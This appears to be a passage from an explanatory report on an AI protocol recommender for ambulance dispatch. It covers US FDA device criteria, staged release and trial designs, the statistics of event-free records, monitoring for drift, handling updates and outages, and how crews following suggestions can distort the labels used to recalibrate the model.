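In the United States, the first legal question is whether the software is a medical device. Congress excluded some decision support software from that definition in 2016. The exclusion has four criteria, and software must meet all of them. The FDA (2026), the federal regulator of drugs and medical devices, explains in non-binding guidance how it interprets the exclusion.

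| Criterion | Would the recommender meet it? |
|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images or signals | Yes, if it uses only typed call data. A version that measured heart rate from video would fail |
| It displays or analyses medical information | Probably, because age and symptoms count |
| It supports a health care professional's decision without directing it | Probably, if a licensed or certified crew sees a list of options. A call-taker may not count as a health care professional |
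| It lets that professional review the basis of the recommendation independently | Probably not, because there is too little time |

The fourth criterion is the main obstacle. In the FDA's view, software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" does not meet it, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for a recommendation. In one of the FDA's examples, software that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a care pathway can fall outside its oversight, but similar software for back pain after an injury, where the patient may need immediate treatment, remains a device.

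A vendor could argue that a crew with an eight-minute drive has time to read the basis of a suggestion, especially if it only proposes what to prepare. That argument is weakest for the sickest patients, whom a wrong suggestion could harm most.

The FDA changed its treatment of time-critical software twice in January 2026. It replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The National Law Review noted that the new text dropped most of the wording that made time-critical software automatically fail the third criterion, but kept it in at least one place. The FDA's correction on 29 January deleted further references to time-critical decisions, though several examples still cite the third and fourth criteria together. The changes matter little for an emergency recommender, because failing either criterion is enough to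 make it a device.

The FDA bases its position on automation bias, which it says increases when people must act urgently. It cites one source on automation bias, a 2004 aerospace conference paper by Cummings. The concern is plausible, but Copenhagen's call-takers also worked under time pressure and barely reacted to their alerts.

Device status would bring the recommender under FDA oversight but would not ban it. The vendor would have to determine which requirements apply before selling the software, and the medical director would still have to approve its use.

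### Four stages of release

A service can then introduce the recommender in stages, so that problems appear while few patients are at risk.

| Stage | What the service measures | What would stop it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Accuracy, calibration, abstentions and speed on live calls | Too many dangerous mix-ups, or suggestions that arrive too late | How crews react |
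| Simulation with crews | Wrong suggestions caught, right ones rejected, time to treatment | A catch rate below the safety case's requirement | How crews behave on ordinary shifts |
| Limited use | Serious events, near misses and software faults | A serious event to which a suggestion may have contributed | Whether patients do better than they would have without it |
| Randomised or stepped introduction | Patient outcomes with and without suggestions | More harm with suggestions than a limit set in advance | Very rare harms, or results at other services |

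In a silent trial, the recommender runs on live calls but staff do not see its output. Unlike replaying old calls, this tests the connection to the dispatch system, so it should reveal faults such as Copenhagen's overloaded server before any crew relies on the software.

A region with 70,000 calls a year would collect about 5,800 in a month. A protocol that crews record on one call in 20 would appear about 290 times, enough to measure a sensitivity near 90% to within about 3.5 percentage points, but a protocol recorded on one call in 5,000 would appear about once. If the safety case requires the top suggestion to be right on 83% of calls, as in the earlier example, the director should not start live use with a lower figure.

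The service also has to decide when analysts may see the hidden output, and it is better to wait until the call has ended. Analysts watching live may see a warning about a heart attack that the crew seems to be missing. Phoning the crew would pass on untested advice and end the silent trial for that call, but staying silent would be hard to defend if the warning proved right.

Simulations measure how many wrong suggestions crews catch. If crews catch 90 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval is about 83% to 94%, which is above the required 81%. If they catch 45 out of 50, the interval is about 79% to 96%, so the true rate could be below 81%. The uncertainty is larger than these intervals show if the same crews handle many of the scenarios. The share of wrong suggestions should also be realistic, because crews who find that half the suggestions are wrong will check more carefully than they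 would at work.

The service could first limit the software to a few paramedic crews, common protocols and hours when an engineer is on duty. Any of those crews should be able to ask a supervisor to switch it off, but only the medical director should be able to switch it back on.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the limited stage covers 3,000 calls without a serious event. If every call has the same probability p of such an event, the probability of a clean record in n calls is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

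(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3 ÷ n.

After 3,000 calls without a serious event, the upper limit on the event rate is about 1 in 1,000. A region with 70,000 calls a year could still have up to about 70 serious events a year. If the true rate were 1 in 3,000, the service would have a 37% chance of seeing none in this stage. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 calls without an event.

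The limit is higher for smaller groups. If 150 of the 3,000 callers needed an interpreter, the limit for their patients is about 1 in 50. These limits hold only if reviewers would have noticed every event. If they would notice only half, the limit for all calls rises to about 1 in 500. The count should exclude calls on which the crew never opened the suggestion and calls from before a major update.

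A clean record also says nothing about benefit, because the same crews might have had no serious events without the software.

### Outcomes that matter to patients

To find out whether the recommender helps, the service has to compare patients' outcomes with and without it. Lee and colleagues want future dispatch studies to measure adverse events, survival and neurological recovery, as well as operational results such as staff workload.

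| Outcome | How to define it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the right treatment | Minutes from the crew's arrival to the first treatment that reviewers judge necessary | The average leaves out patients who never received it |
| Wrong treatment | A drug or procedure given to a patient who did not meet its conditions | The crew may have chosen the right protocol and still given the wrong drug |
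| Delay | Extra minutes before treatment or departure for hospital | Sicker patients may need longer care at the scene |
| Harm | An injury or decline that wrong, late or missing treatment probably caused | Very sick patients may decline despite good care |

The service should report the share of patients treated within eight minutes alongside the average time to treatment, because the average leaves out patients who never receive the drug. Suppose ten patients need epinephrine. Without suggestions, all ten receive it after six minutes. With suggestions, eight receive it after four minutes and two never do, because their crews followed another protocol. The average time to treatment improves from six minutes to four, but the share treated within eight minutes falls from 100% to 80%.

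Treatment times are easier to study than deaths. Suppose crews record the cardiac protocol on 10% of calls, and the time to the first ECG has a standard deviation (typical spread) of six minutes. With the usual statistical settings, detecting a 30-second improvement requires about 2,260 cardiac patients in each group, which the region would see in about eight months. Detecting a fall in deaths from 6% to 5% requires about 8,100 in each group, or more than two years of calls. Time to the first ECG is therefore a practical main outcome for a trial, but an improvement in it would not show that more patients survive.

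### Randomising calls or introducing the software in steps

The simplest trial shows suggestions on a random half of calls. The same crews handle both groups of calls, in the same weeks and under the same protocols. The drawback, as in Copenhagen, is that crews may apply what they learn from the suggestions to calls without them.

Randomising whole crews avoids most of this but needs more calls, because one crew's calls tend to resemble each other. The usual correction multiplies the number of calls by

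1 + (calls per crew − 1) × correlation between calls of the same crew.

With 100 calls per crew and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is about 3, so the safety case would need about 22,000 calls per group instead of 7,400.

In a stepped introduction, stations start using the recommender in random order, perhaps two more each month, until all of them have it. This suits a service that can train only a few crews at a time. But later calls are more likely to have suggestions, so the effects of a winter flu epidemic or a new protocol can be mistaken for effects of the software unless the analysis accounts for the date. The plan also commits the service to giving every station the software before anyone knows whether it works. Randomising by call is the better first test if the software can reliably hide suggestions.

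In either design, an independent committee should review harms at planned intervals, using limits set before the trial. If it checks the results every week and reacts to any difference, it will probably stop a safe system by chance.

### Monitoring by protocol and patient group

A recommender can become less accurate after a successful trial. Lee and colleagues attribute this risk to changes in dispatch terminology, protocols, the mix of patients and available resources. In Nanning, for example, a fall in critical outcomes helped make the severity scores too high.

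The service can monitor the inputs every day. Warning signs include more calls with no age, more calls in vague categories such as "sick person", shorter typed descriptions and a sudden change in how often the software suggests each protocol. These signs can reveal a problem weeks before reviewed cases do, although none of them shows that the suggestions are wrong.

The service should check accuracy, calibration, dangerous mix-ups and abstentions separately for each protocol, and for groups such as older patients, women and callers who use an interpreter. If it tests 43 protocols every month at the usual 5% significance level, about two will appear to have changed even when none has. Requiring the same warning in two consecutive months reduces this to about one false alarm every nine months, but delays confirming a real problem by a month. A reviewer should look at every dangerous mix-up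 straight away.

Monthly figures for small groups will mostly reflect chance, so it is better to use figures from the past 12 months. The medical director should still see the individual cases in which a patient came to harm.

### Changed protocols, updates and outages

Some changes will break the recommender on a known date. If New York split its chest pain protocol in two, a model trained on earlier calls could not choose between the two new protocols. The director could show both protocol names under one suggestion, or switch that suggestion off until a new silent trial has produced enough labelled calls.

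Changes to call scripts are easier to miss, especially if a different organisation runs the dispatch centre. If call-takers start asking whether chest pain gets worse when the chest is pressed, for example, the typed line will contain words that were rare in the model's training data. The dispatch centre should therefore warn the ambulance service before changing a question or a category.

Recalibration can also change what crews see. Suppose it lowers a patient's score for severe allergic reaction from 0.06 to 0.04. The new score may be more accurate, but it falls below the 0.05 cut-off, so the prompt to prepare epinephrine disappears. Before each update, the service should run the previous month's calls through the current and updated versions and give the director a list of calls where the display would differ.

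The model, calibration, cut-offs, hard rules and list of protocols all affect the display, so one version number should cover them together. The service should keep the previous version ready to restore and avoid updates in the middle of a shift. It should not let the model retrain automatically on new calls, because crews would then be using a version that nobody had approved.

During an outage, the screen should show "Suggestions unavailable", and the crew should work from its offline copy of the protocols. Lee and colleagues recommend fallback procedures for interruptions, low-confidence predictions, incomplete audio and disagreement with the model. The service should rehearse outages with crews who have used the recommender for months, because they are the most likely to depend on it.

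Comparing care during outages, when crews work without suggestions, with care during normal hours could make the recommender look better than it is. Outages may happen mostly during storms or very busy periods, when care would be slower anyway.

### When suggestions change the labels

Once crews see suggestions, the protocols they record are no longer independent labels. Suppose 100 patients each have a suggestion with a score of 0.70, and crews would have recorded the suggested protocol for 70 of them without seeing it. If the service shows the suggestions and a third of the other 30 crews follow them, the records will agree with the software in 80 cases.

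If the service recalibrates on these records, the displayed score rises to 0.80. The higher score may persuade more crews to follow the suggestion. If half of the 30 now do so, agreement reaches 85%, and the next recalibration raises the score again, even though the software has no new information about the patients.

The same effect can hide a real decline. Suppose a change in the call script means that crews without suggestions would now agree in only 60 of 100 cases. If crews follow the suggestion in a third of the other 40, the records will show about 73% agreement, which would look like a small improvement on the original 70%.

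Each remedy has a cost.

| Remedy | What it provides | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold suggestions on a random share of calls | Labels that the suggestion on that call did not influence | Those patients lose any benefit from the suggestion |
| Ask doctors to review cases without seeing the suggestion | A judgement of what the patient needed | Doctors' time, and more people reading private records |
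| Use hospital diagnoses | Evidence from later examinations and tests | Little information on patients who stay at home, and more sharing of data |
| Train only on calls from before launch | Labels free of the software's influence | The model becomes outdated, which may harm later patients |

Withholding suggestions on some calls gives the clearest measurement of agreement. If the region withheld them on 5% of calls, it would have 3,500 such calls a year. Measuring agreement near 70% to within three percentage points would take about 900 of these calls, or about three months. A protocol recorded on one call in 5,000 would come up in them less than once a year on average.

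Whether it is fair to withhold suggestions from some patients depends on whether a trial has shown a benefit. Until then, nobody can say which group is better off. If a trial shows that suggestions prevent two wrong protocol choices in every 1,000 calls, withholding them from 3,500 patients a year would mean about seven extra wrong choices. The director could reduce the share of patients affected, or always show suggestions for emergencies where minutes matter, though the second option would leave those emergencies without labels. Patients usually can't consent during an emergency, so an ethics committee should review the plan and the service should publish it.

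Independent review does not require withholding suggestions from anyone. Reviewing 100 cases a month takes about 17 hours of doctors' time, at the ten minutes per case assumed earlier. But reviewers depend partly on the crew's report, which the suggestion may have influenced. A paramedic who expects a heart attack may write down that the patient was sweating but leave out that his chest hurt when she pressed on it. A doctor who never saw the suggestion would then still reach the conclusion it favoured.

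A reasonable plan is to withhold suggestions on a small random share of lower-risk calls, and to review a random sample of calls with and without suggestions. The calls without suggestions can supply labels for recalibrating the system on common protocols. For rare and dangerous protocols, the service will have to review every case, using hospital findings where it can get them.
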